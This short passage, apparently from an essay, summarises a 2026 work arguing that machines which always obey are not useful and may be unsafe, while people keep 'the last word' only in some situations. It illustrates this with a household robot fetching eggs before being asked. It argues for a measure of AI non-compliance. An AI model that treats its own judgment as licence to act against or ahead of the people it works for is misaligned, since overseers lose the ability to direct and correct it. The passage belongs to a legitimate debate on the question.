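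*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that a machine that always obeys isn't useful and may be unsafe, but that people should have "the last word" in at least some situations. For the robot by the fridge, that could mean going to get the eggs before she asks and turning back if she says no.
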